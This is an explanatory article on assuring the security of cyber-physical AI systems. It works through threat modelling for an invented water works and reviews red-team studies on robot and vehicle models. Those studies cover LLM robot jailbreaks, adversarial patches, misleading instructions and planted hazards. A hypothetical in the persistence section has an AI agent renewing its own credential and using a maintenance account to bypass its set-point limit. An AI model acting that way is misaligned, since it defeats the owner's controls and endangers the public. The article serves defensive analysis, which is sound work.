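# Security assurance for cyber-physical AI systems: what threat models, red-team tests, access reviews, rollback plans and monitoring can establish

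## Cyber-physical AI systems and what security assurance claims

In a cyber-physical AI system, a learned model's output influences physical equipment through sensors, software and actuators. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots that navigate by camera, and treatment plants where a model chooses the chemical dose. In factories and utilities, such systems are part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that organisations are putting more AI into OT and that this creates new openings for attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

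Security assurance is justified confidence, based on stated evidence and assumptions, that a system resists specified threats. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "secure", because the owner must name the threats and show the grounds for confidence. The definition does not specify what the system should then be allowed to do, such as run for a day, run indefinitely, or control more of the plant.

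### The control loop and the model's place in it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic unit of operational technology (OT) as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the set-point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or motor, carries out the command, the physical process changes, and the sensor measures again. A household thermostat works this way. Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop choosing the set-point that an inner loop holds. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

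A learned model can fill several roles in a control system. It can sit outside the control loop, using the same measurements as the operator to recommend an action that a person takes or ignores. It can estimate a quantity that no sensor measures directly, and the controller then acts on the estimate. It can choose the set-point and leave a conventional controller to reach it. Or it can replace the controller, as in a robot whose model turns camera images directly into motor commands. People have the least opportunity to reject the model's output in this last role, because no operator can review commands that change every few milliseconds.

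The example here is an invented water works, and its figures come from no regulation or real plant. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, adjusts the chlorine set-point between 1.0 and 3.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The chlorine in the water must never exceed 4.0 mg/L. A conventional controller, with no learned model, can take over from the agent. The agent signs in to the plant's network with a credential, a digital proof of identity, which expires every day.

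The 3.0 limit applies to what the agent may request, and the 4.0 mg/L limit applies to what may be in the water. If a sensor reads low or a pump sticks open, the concentration in the water could exceed 4.0 mg/L even if the agent never requests more than 3.0.

Engineers locate such components with the Purdue model, which sorts the devices and networks of an industrial site into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, matched AI uses to these levels in joint guidance of December 2025:

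| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that switch equipment | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software and operator displays for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
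| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide management systems and archives of process data | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary office and company IT | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported plant data |

Predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, typically work at Levels 4 and 5. The invented agent belongs at Level 2, but it does more than most of the uses in the table. The typical Level 2 model only raises an alert, while this agent writes a value that a Level 1 controller acts on.

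A component's level is a poor guide to its authority, however. In the networked architecture that NIST describes for the industrial "internet of things", the enterprise tier can issue control commands to the tiers below it, so software in an office or a cloud data centre may be able to operate a valve. Software that can't issue commands can still cause physical effects by influencing a person who can. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risk in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical electricity grid whose AI assistant supports the operators' decisions. An attacker corrupts a source from which the assistant retrieves information. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. A hypothetical scenario can't show how often operators would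 follow such advice, but it is reason enough not to assume that an advisory system has no physical consequences.

### Safety, security and how one becomes the other

Functional safety is about whether equipment and its protective devices operate correctly, so that people, property and the environment are not harmed. Security is about whether anyone can read, alter or block information and systems without authorization, and textbooks divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Protecting data is the first priority in an ordinary office network, whereas NIST ranks human safety first and protection of the process second in operational technology (OT).

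Many hazardous plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. A safe state is a physical condition that the equipment can reach and hold without causing harm. Switching equipment off doesn't always achieve this. A water works that stopped its chlorine pump but kept supplying its customers would be sending out undisinfected water. Designers historically kept safety systems physically and logically apart from the control system, though NIST notes that some modern ones communicate with it. This makes information easier to share, but presumably also gives an intruder in the control system a possible route into the safety system.

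Safety and security engineers reason differently about failure. A safety engineer can often treat breakdowns as chance events. If two independent pumps each fail rarely, both will very rarely fail together, so a spare pump adds a great deal of protection. But an attacker with one stolen password may be able to stop both, which is why NIST cautions that redundancy may not be a sufficient countermeasure against a malicious attack. Similarly, a thousand days without incident are decent evidence about the reliability of a valve that wears out, but much weaker evidence that a system would withstand an attacker who has not yet tried.

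MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists two aims that have no close counterpart in an office network. One is to impair process control, which means manipulating, disabling or damaging the physical process. The other is to inhibit the response function, which means preventing safety devices and operators from reacting to a hazard. An attack that combined them at the water works would raise the chlorine dose while holding the displayed reading at a normal value.

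Attackers can disrupt physical equipment by changing ordinary network settings. In July 2026 they reached internet-connected PLCs at American water utilities and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Operators lost sight of the connected equipment and in some cases lost its function too, according to IC3's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an FBI alert. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that water pressure fell in Clayton County, Georgia, and the utility told customers to boil their water, although service returned within hours and officials said the attacks had not affected drinking water. These were ordinary controllers, so the episode shows how digital access can lead to physical effects but is not evidence about AI. In a related series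 of attacks, intruders also manipulated the data on operators' displays, according to FBI and CISA's advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Human supervision is a weaker safeguard if attackers can change the data that supervisors rely on.

Security measures can also do harm. Restarting a suspect machine is routine in an office, but many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead. A password prompt that delays an operator in an emergency is a hazard. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, which rules out some of the quickest responses to an intrusion or a misbehaving agent.

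### Persistence and privilege escalation

A privilege is a person's, program's or agent's right to read, change or command something. Least privilege means granting only the rights a task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The water works applies this by letting the agent change only one set-point, within one range, and by giving it a credential that lasts a day.

Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond what the owner granted. For example, someone escalates privileges by signing in with an account that can only view tank levels, finding an engineer's password in an unprotected file and using it to rewrite the pump program. CISA explains in its copy of MITRE's catalogue that intruders can often enter a network with few rights but need higher permissions to achieve their objectives.

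Persistence means continuing to run, or keeping access, across restarts, credential changes, updates or the end of a task. For example, an intruder might add a few lines to a controller's start-up code so that a hidden connection reopens whenever staff reboot the device, even after they change the passwords. MITRE lists start-up code and altered firmware, the low-level software inside a device, among the methods of persistence. In practice, persistence overlaps with privilege escalation, which means gaining higher rights on a system. MITRE notes in the general version of its catalogue that the operating system features that keep a program running can also run it with higher rights.

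A plant controller ought to resume work after a power cut. Persistence becomes a fault when a system continues after its permission has ended, which an owner can recognise only if the permission had an end.

Unlike MITRE's definitions, the ones above don't mention an adversary, because an AI agent can persist and escalate its privileges in the course of its task, without an intruder. For example, operators might tell the water-works agent, which has access to the plant's task scheduler, to keep chlorine steady all week. Its credential expires each night and interrupts the work. If the agent schedules a job that obtains a fresh credential before each expiry, it persists beyond what anyone approved. If the plant's software then rejects a set-point of 3.2 mg/L and the agent sends the same value through a maintenance account, it has escalated its privileges. The agent can do both without malice,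 because the credential expiry and the permitted range obstruct its goal and it has tools for getting round them.

Thapa and colleagues likewise count misaligned objectives, along with unsafe handoffs and lost human oversight, among the ways people lose effective control of an AI system in infrastructure. Governments have begun to address the problem in general terms. In October 2026, US agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance that urges AI developers to stop models from escaping test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

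Both terms describe what happened to rights and running programs, not why it happened. This helps a plant owner because an unapproved credential is visible in the records whether an outsider planted it or the agent created it. The cause still matters for the repair, but it may be hard to establish because an attacker can steer an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads.

### The claim and the evidence for it

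An assessor cannot check a claim as vague as "the agent is secure." A usable claim for the water works might be that a person who can alter the messages and documents the agent reads, but who has no plant credentials, cannot bring the water above 4.0 mg/L while the agent runs its present version and the conventional controller is ready to take over. This claim doesn't cover a contractor who has an engineer's password. It lapses when the supplier replaces the model, or when the conventional controller is out of service for repairs.

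The deployment envelope is the set of limits an owner places on a system's operation: the conditions, actions, rates, software version and period within which it is allowed to run. Thapa and colleagues use the similar idea of "bounded deployment", which means deliberately limiting a system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of a failure can spread.

Five kinds of evidence bear on a claim of this sort, and each answers a question of its own:

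- A threat model states what needs protection, from whom, with what access and abilities, and by which routes harm could come. It answers the question of which dangers the owner has to consider.
- A red-team test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail as an adversary would. It answers whether particular attacks work, often with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's stated goal.
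- An access review answers which privileges each person, program and agent really holds, and whether their tasks still need them.
- A rollback exercise answers whether staff can return the software, model, configuration or permissions to an earlier version known to work, and how long that takes.
- A monitoring record answers whether the system has stayed inside its envelope so far. It comes from a runtime monitor, a component that checks this during operation and triggers a response if the system strays.

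An assurance case is a structured argument that can connect the evidence to the claim and set out the claim's assumptions and known doubts. Authorisation is the decision by an accountable person or body to accept the remaining risk and permit the system to operate within defined limits. At the water works, that decision would cover one agent, one range of set-points and one version of the software.

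NIST puts the working life of operational technology (OT) components at ten to fifteen years and sometimes longer. An AI model, its instructions and the tools it can use may change many times over the life of a single pump, but a test result applies only to the version tested.

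## Threat models: evidence from analysis

A threat model records which attacks on a system matter, a decision that must come before testing. Analysts write it from drawings, documents and conversations with staff, without attacking the system, so they can start while it is still a design. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps: draw the system and mark what needs protection, list the threats, choose countermeasures, and check that nothing important is missing. The last step is the hardest because nobody has a complete list of threats to check against.

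### From losses to assumptions

The analysis starts with losses, which are the outcomes the owner cannot accept. For the invented water works, the two losses are customers falling ill from the water and the town losing its supply. Theft of tank readings is not a loss in this sense, though it might help an attacker cause one.

The analysts next set the system boundary, which separates what they examine from what they take on trust. At the water works they examine the agent (its model, instructions and tools), the documents it reads, the chlorine sensor, the dosing pump and its controller, and the operators and their displays. They take the power supply on trust. A drawing of the system can also leave things out by accident. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval or any record, for example to troubleshoot equipment. If an engineer pastes pump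 settings into a public chatbot, the official drawing will not show it.

A trust boundary is a line inside the system where rights change. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene among these rights. The water works therefore has trust boundaries between the agent and outside documents, between the agent and the pump's controller (which rejects set-points outside 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L), and between the agent and the operators (who can switch the agent off). The drawing should include the operators because attackers can target them too, by bribery or coercion as well as with false data.

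"A hacker" is too vague an adversary to test against, so analysts describe each one by goal, access, knowledge and resources:

| Adversary and goal | Access | Knowledge and resources | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who wants to make customers ill | Can change documents and messages that the agent reads; has no plant credentials | Knows how such agents usually work; can try many times | Plants a false report of contamination, so that the agent requests more chlorine |
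| Contractor who wants a ransom | Has an engineer's password | Knows the plant's layout | Rewrites the pump program and demands payment to restore it |
| Intruder at the model's supplier who wants to disrupt the town | Can alter a model update | Skilled, patient and well funded | Hides harmful behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions |
| The agent, with no aim beyond its task | Has its own credential and tools | Knows whatever its tools reveal about the plant | Works around a limit that obstructs the task |

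The previous section's claim about the 4.0 mg/L limit covers only the outsider. The owner needs separate claims and evidence for the contractor, the supplier and the agent's own behaviour, or must openly accept those risks.

The analysis leaves a list of assumptions. The water works assumes that the pump's controller rejects out-of-range values, that the conventional controller is ready to take over, and that the agent can't reach the maintenance account. Each assumption can become false without any change to the threat model, so each needs a named person to check it.

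### Finding the attack routes

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, directs analysts to look for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as another person or program), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service (making something unavailable) and elevation of privilege (also called privilege escalation). *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) explains that analysts first draw a data-flow diagram, which shows people and outside systems, programs, stores of data and the flows between them. They then check each element against a chart of the threats that apply to its type. For example, they consider spoofing and repudiation for an outside person, and all six threats for a program. For the flow of sensor readings at the water works, tampering could mean that an intruder makes the chlorine level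 look lower than it is.

This routine turns up ordinary weaknesses that people tend to overlook when they think mainly about the AI. Microsoft's *Threat Model* for its Physical AI Toolchain, cloud software for training and running the models that control robots, lists eight trust boundaries and 19 threats. The one critical threat is a configuration file on an operator's workstation that contains readable passwords and storage keys. Another threat is a service credential that lasts a year and is not replaced automatically. Because Microsoft limited the analysis to computing infrastructure, none of the threats involves an image designed to mislead a robot's model, or a robot that hits someone. The owner of an actual robot would need a further analysis. Categories can also make coverage look more complete than it is. The only threat listed under repudiation is credentials leaking into logs,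 which is really information disclosure, and nearly the same threat appears again under that heading.

To build an attack tree, analysts put the attacker's goal at the root and draw branches for the ways to reach it, marking which branches are alternatives and which steps an attacker must complete together. Suppose the root is "water above 4.0 mg/L". One branch is to rewrite the pump program with an engineer's stolen password. Another combines two steps: make the sensor read low, and get the agent to request a high set-point. Preventing either step blocks the second branch but not the first. Attack trees are good at exposing such combinations of digital, physical and AI weaknesses, but they depend heavily on analysts' ability to imagine each branch. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre with 63 students, in which attack trees seemed to produce more threats than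 misuse cases, which are written accounts of how someone could abuse a function. The experiment did not assess whether the threats were correct.

MITRE's catalogues supply ideas for the branches. ATT&CK for ICS lists techniques against industrial control systems. ATLAS is its counterpart for AI systems and includes poisoned training data, instructions planted in text that a model reads, and inputs designed to make a model misclassify what it sees. Analysts ask whether each technique could work at their site. The water works needs both catalogues, because falsifying a sensor reading is an industrial technique and planting a contamination report is an attack on AI. The analysts could not learn from either catalogue that the two attacks together could push this plant's water above 4.0 mg/L. The catalogues also cover only techniques that someone has already recorded.

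### STPA-Sec at the water works

STPA-Sec extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to cover attackers. Nancy Leveson developed STPA on the view that accidents result from inadequate control and not just from chains of component failures, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains. Analysts name the losses and the hazards that lead to them, then diagram who controls what and what feedback they receive. They then look for unsafe control actions, work out what could cause them, and derive requirements that would prevent them.

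At the water works there are two hazards: chlorine above 4.0 mg/L, and too little chlorine to disinfect the water. Either could make customers ill or force the works to cut off the supply. The control action is the agent's choice of set-point. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) has analysts consider four ways in which a control action can cause a hazard: nobody provides it, someone provides it when it is unsafe, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong duration. Three unsafe control actions at the water works are:

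- **Not provided:** the agent leaves the set-point at 1.0 mg/L when dirtier river water arrives and needs more chlorine.
- **Provided when unsafe:** the agent raises the set-point from 2.0 to 3.0 mg/L while the sensor reads 1.5 mg/L too low. The pump's controller adds chlorine until the reading is 3.0, at which point the water contains 4.5.
- **Wrong duration:** the agent keeps the set-point at 3.0 mg/L while staff add another 1.5 mg/L by hand in a storage tank beyond the sensor. The water again reaches 4.5.

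In the storage tank case, the sensor is accurate, the controller holds its set-point and the agent stays within its range. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that losses can happen this way, with every component in the loop working properly. Analysts who checked the components one at a time would probably miss the problem. The paper also argues that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to handle when an AI system acts faster than the people who supervise it.

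The agent might raise the set-point while the sensor reads low for several reasons. Dirt on the probe could have gradually lowered the readings. An intruder on the plant's network could have altered them. An outsider could have planted a contamination report while the sensor was already faulty. Or the model could have seen few faulty sensors in training, and so learned to treat any low reading as a need for more chlorine. This last scenario is specific to the learned component, and analysts can't find it by reading the control rules because nobody wrote them down. *RL-STPA* argues that the steps of STPA map clearly onto conventionally engineered parts but need reinterpretation for a learned control policy.

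One requirement deals with all four scenarios. The plant must have a second chlorine sensor, on wiring that neither the agent nor the plant's network can reach. If the two readings differ by more than 0.5 mg/L, the plant must reject the agent's set-points, alert an operator and hand dosing to the conventional controller, which uses the second sensor. As long as the second sensor is accurate and the readings agree to within 0.5 mg/L, a set-point of 3.0 mg/L can produce at most 3.5 mg/L in the water. But if the second sensor is the faulty one, the handover could itself cause an overdose, so the analysts must also examine that new control action.

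The requirement works whether the cause is dirt or an intruder. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, make the general point that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. The water-works analysis doesn't show how the intruder got onto the network. STRIDE and ATT&CK for ICS are better suited to that question.

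### How complete and accurate threat models are

Researchers usually judge a threat model by comparing it with a reference list that experts have compiled. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference threats that the analysts found. If a team reports ten threats, eight of them correct, and the experts' list has twenty, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4.

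Most of the controlled studies are of students using STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years as they analysed an online newspaper system. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) describes an experiment in which students analysed a home monitoring system, with one group examining each element separately and the other examining pairs of interacting elements. Mbaka and Tuma repeated that comparison with smaller teams and less time in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022).

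| Study | Participants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years one and two | 41 students | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year three | 16 students | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | 110 students | About 0.6 in both groups | 0.62 by element, 0.49 by interaction |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 0.40 by element, 0.43 by interaction | Not measured |

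In the first two years of the newspaper study, the average team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Teams varied widely; one found 53 and overlooked only two. Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. An owner therefore can't rely on analysts' own judgment of how thorough they were.

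In both home-monitoring experiments, students found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than other kinds. This gap matters for a plant whose AI agent might work around its limits.

Professionals appear to make fewer mistakes. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from the greatest risks, in case studies at two automotive organisations. Teams found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority ones. Neither team reported an incorrect threat, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats had too little detail because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a vulnerability. Precision also does not measure how many threats a team overlooked.

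Even the recall figures may be too high. In the newspaper study, the experts built their reference list from STRIDE's catalogue of sample threats, so a threat outside that catalogue could not count as missed. The student systems were also conventional software, so it's unclear how much better or worse analysts would do on a system with a learned component.

The wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied something closer to a cyber-physical AI system. The defenders used STPA-Sec to protect a swarm of surveillance drones that an AI agent helped to control. The attackers used a modified version of the method and had incomplete knowledge of the system. Both teams named the same four losses, but the defenders missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. The defenders had anticipated ten of the 21 attacks that the attackers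 devised, and ten of the 21 at least partly succeeded.

In one successful attack, intruders created ambiguous signals, and the drone left its route to investigate them, as it was designed to do. In another, intruders wore printed patterns that make a vision model overlook people, and the teams concluded that only practical testing could determine the outcome. The percentages come from a single exercise in which at least some attacks seem to have been judged on paper, so they are weak evidence about other teams. The exercise does show that an analysis designed to look at the whole system can still miss about half of the attacks an opponent thinks of.

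Language models could help with this work, but the published results are modest. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on assigning STRIDE categories to threats against 5G networks. The highest accuracy was 72 per cent, and the models with better precision had worse recall. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations, including models adapted to telecommunications and cybersecurity. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling.

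For cyber-physical systems, *SMSI* (2026) used the model Gemma-4 26B to match known software vulnerabilities to ATT&CK techniques. The model's first suggestion was right for 51.8 per cent of the 419 vulnerabilities in one dataset and 37.8 per cent of the 302 in another. The best text-matching method was right for 13.1 per cent of the larger dataset.

All three studies tested whether a model could label a known problem, which is probably easier than noticing a threat that nobody has listed. Newer models have since replaced those in the 2025 study, so the 72 per cent figure may understate what current models can do. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) tests discovery more directly by counting how many deliberate flaws in test applications an AI-assisted tool and Microsoft's tool each cover. Those flaws are a firmer reference than one expert's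 opinion, although real systems also contain unintentional flaws.

### What the analysis leaves open

The most obvious limit of threat models is that they can omit threats. Recall in the student studies was between 0.3 and 0.6, so an owner should expect a first threat model to be incomplete, and its length does not indicate what is missing.

Assumptions about attackers can also become outdated even when the plant hasn't changed. Thapa and colleagues note that infrastructure security has traditionally assumed bounded behaviour, separated networks and decisions at human speed, and that frontier AI challenges all three assumptions. They also expect AI to make attacks cheaper and allow more people to attempt them. AI agents can also attack industrial networks themselves. An owner who once dismissed a long, multi-stage attack as too expensive for a criminal may have to reconsider.

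A threat model also doesn't establish how likely an attack is. It shows a possible route, but whether someone takes it depends on the attacker's motives and alternatives. Analysts often attach ratings or scores, which are sensitive to the assumed scenario. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives an attack that wastes a model's processing capacity a higher severity score if the attacker needs no special privileges than if the attacker needs high ones. Such scores help to rank repairs, but they aren't probabilities of attack, and the water works has no record of past attacks on its agent from which to estimate one.

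Defenders of threat modelling can reply that its purpose is to set the scope for later tests, not to prove a system secure. If a red team fails in a hundred attempts, the result means little until the owner knows what access the team had and which losses it tried to cause. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance with agencies from five countries, tells organisations to require a threat model from an AI system's main developer and to use it when they assess threats and plan protections. I think the defenders are right about the purpose, but it also means that an omission in the threat model can carry over into every test based on it.

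A second team can partly remedy this by building its own threat model without seeing the first, as the attackers did in the drone wargame.

The reply also depends on revising the analysis when the model changes. The NSA recommends a full evaluation, including security tests, whenever an organisation changes to a new version of a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities. If the model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards can cover, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If the water works' supplier delivered a version of the agent that could write and run its own programs, the analysts would have to check again whether it could reach the maintenance account. Until they had, the owner would have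 to keep the old version or disable the new ability.

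## Red-team experiments on the models that steer robots and vehicles

A threat model lists attacks that might work, and red-team testers try some of them. Many recent tests concern vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots. At each step the model receives a camera image, readings of the robot's position and a written instruction such as "pick up the cup". It outputs the next movement of the arm and gripper, the robot carries it out, and the camera takes a new image. The model learned its behaviour from recorded examples rather than written rules, so engineers have to put it in awkward situations and watch what the robot does.

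Testers create those situations in four main ways. They add or move ordinary objects in the scene. They place a patch, a printed picture with a pattern computed to mislead the model, in the camera's view. They give the model misleading instructions. They also disturb sensors, for example by dazzling a camera, sending false signals to a radar or changing the image before it reaches the model. Changing the image usually requires access to the robot's network or firmware, so testers who do this assume that an intrusion has already succeeded.

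Most of the experiments were run in simulation, where a collision causes no physical damage. Two of the studies below use LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up and moves household objects.

### What the attacker knows and can try

A test result depends heavily on the attacker's access. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has access to the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training). A grey-box attacker has access to part of it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results.

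Their own experiments used one robot system for each level of access. A program called RoboPAIR had one language model reword a harmful request until the language model controlling the robot complied. The white-box target was a self-driving model from Nvidia, which the researchers tested on seven video clips rather than in a moving car. The grey-box target was a Jackal ground robot that used GPT-4o to plan, and the black-box target was a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5. RoboPAIR often succeeded in every attempt. Much newer models have since replaced both GPT models, so the success rates are out of date.

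"Black-box" attacks can differ greatly in how much access they have to the target model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker query the target about 205,000 times to make each patch. In a separate analysis, the patch made the robot fail in 49 per cent of runs when the attacker had 12,800 queries and in all runs with the full number. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) allowed no practice queries. Their attackers prepared each case on other models and then had one attempt at the target. A query limit would hinder the first attacker, unless they could buy the same robot and practise on it, but would not hinder the second.

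### Misleading instructions and altered images

Lou and colleagues compared attacks through text with attacks through images on the same 832 cases. They ran the tests without moving any robots, giving each of 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, an image of a physical scene and a question about it. The scenes covered driving, robots handling objects and five other domains. The researchers applied 12 methods, including a simple control, to every case and scored 129,792 answers. They counted a wrong answer as a successful attack.

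| Test | Wrong answers, average of 13 models |
|---|---|
| No attack | 32.9% |
| Patch confined to small regions of the image | 33.0% |
| Control: the image blended with one that shows a wrong answer | 44.8% |
| Misleading text in an added image | 49.4% |
| Most effective alteration of the image itself | 54.6% |
| Misleading text added to the question | 64.8% |

Without any attack, the models got about a third of the questions wrong. Misleading text in the question raised the error rate by 32 percentage points, while the patch barely changed it. The most effective image alteration raised it by 22 points, but that was only 10 points more than the control, which was not carefully tuned. Much of the alteration's effect could therefore come from any visible hint of the wrong answer.

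Larger models were not much safer. In one family, a model with 122 billion parameters answered more of the unaltered cases correctly than one with 9 billion, but misleading text caused both to fail in about 64 per cent of cases. The highest failure rate in the study, 76.8 per cent, occurred when misleading text was used against a model that Nvidia had trained further for physical reasoning.

The study also tested three defences that clean the input before the model receives it. One cleans both text and images, and it reduced the success rate of misleading text from 65.6 to 43.9 per cent across nine models. The other two clean only images and left the rate at about 65 per cent. No defence worked against every kind of attack, and the one that cleans text made the models slightly more vulnerable to text inside an image. An owner who tested only one kind of attack could therefore choose the wrong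 defence.

Tools for examining the image didn't reliably help either. Giving models a tool to zoom in and rotate parts of the image reduced the success of visual attacks by up to 5.7 points for some models and increased it by up to 5.0 for others. The tool works on the same altered image, so it can magnify the misleading part.

These rates measure wrong answers, which don't always lead to wrong movements. A separate controller might reject the resulting command, as the pump's controller at the water works rejects a set-point above 3.0 mg/L.

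### Hazards placed in the scene

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one object to a simulated LIBERO scene, in a place where the robot arm was likely to meet it. They did not tamper with the instruction or the camera image, and the robot could still have completed its task safely. If the robot committed no safety violation, they moved the object slightly and tried again, up to ten times. They counted violations that occur in a single moment, build up over time, or require one event to follow another.

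Across six VLA models and ten groups of scenarios, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9 per cent for OpenVLA, an open-source model, to 95.5 per cent for π0.5, a newer one. In most unsafe runs, the robot was working on its task and had not broken down.

The rates apply to scenes that the researchers had adjusted to cause trouble. Before the adjustments, the models behaved unsafely in 38.7 to 57.0 per cent of single trials. Even the unadjusted scenes were not typical, because the researchers had chosen the object's position and checked that it could cause the violation. For the same scenes and models, the range rose to 49.0 to 82.6 per cent when the researchers counted a success if at least one of five trials was unsafe. A success rate therefore means little unless the study also states how many trials it allowed for each success.

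OpenVLA's low rate of unsafe behaviour is not good evidence that it is safe, because it may fail before it reaches the hazard. An improved version completed 97.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5 per cent for the original, but it was also unsafe more often, at 90.5 against 64.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better may be more likely to trigger a hazard. On violations that need a sequence of events, OpenVLA's rates were between 23 and 28 per cent and every other model's were 70 per cent or higher, which fits this explanation. An owner who upgrades to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the old model's rate still holds.

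The researchers repeated the test on real Franka robot arms with π0.5 and its predecessor, π0. The robots completed three ordinary tasks more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers put a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials, with ten trials per task. The sample is small, but the rate was measured on physical equipment. Someone could create the same scene by accident by leaving a knife on the table.

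Zhang and colleagues then built a guard that monitors π0's internal signals and stops the robot when it predicts danger. On tasks like those in its training data, the guard cut unsafe behaviour from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent. On new tasks, it cut the rate from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent, and the robot's success at ordinary work fell by 10 percentage points. They trained the guard on scenes made by the same method as the test scenes, so it could well do worse against a different kind of hazard.

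### How to read an attack success rate

Han and colleagues tested patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their attacker could put one patch in the robot's view but could not change the instruction, the model or the robot. Against OpenVLA in LIBERO, the attack success rate was 100 per cent with white-box access and 86.0 per cent with black-box access.

Any run in which the robot failed to finish its task counted as a success for the attacker. But OpenVLA also failed without an attack, in 23.5 per cent of runs with no patch and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one, perhaps because the patch covered part of the scene or looked unlike anything in training. The harmless patch is the better baseline because it differs from the attack patch only in the picture it shows. Against that baseline, the black-box attack raised the failure rate by 46.5 percentage points, from 39.5 to 86.0 per cent, and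 the white-box attack raised it by 60.5 points.

The average also hides large differences between LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| Task group | Failed with no patch | Failed with harmless patch | Failed with black-box patch | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27.0% | 100.0% | 73 points |
| Object | 11.6% | 38.0% | 96.0% | 58 points |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 68.0% | 42 points |
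| Long | 46.3% | 67.0% | 80.0% | 13 points |

On the long tasks, the attack success rate was 80 per cent, but the robot failed in two-thirds of runs even with a harmless picture in view, so the attack added 13 percentage points out of a possible 33. The same attack stopped every run of the spatial tasks, almost three-quarters of which would otherwise have succeeded. A policy that often fails without an attack is a poor subject for this kind of measurement, because the attack has few successful runs to disrupt. The result is clearer for the other model in the study, π0-FAST, which failed in 20.8 per cent of runs with a harmless patch and in every run with an attack patch, under both kinds of access.

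The study also reports 79.3 per cent for black-box patches in a "physical" setting. The researchers made these patches with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world recordings, but tested them in the LIBERO simulator, not on real robots. On the long tasks, 74 per cent of runs failed with these patches, against 67 per cent with the harmless patch. If each figure rests on about 100 runs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

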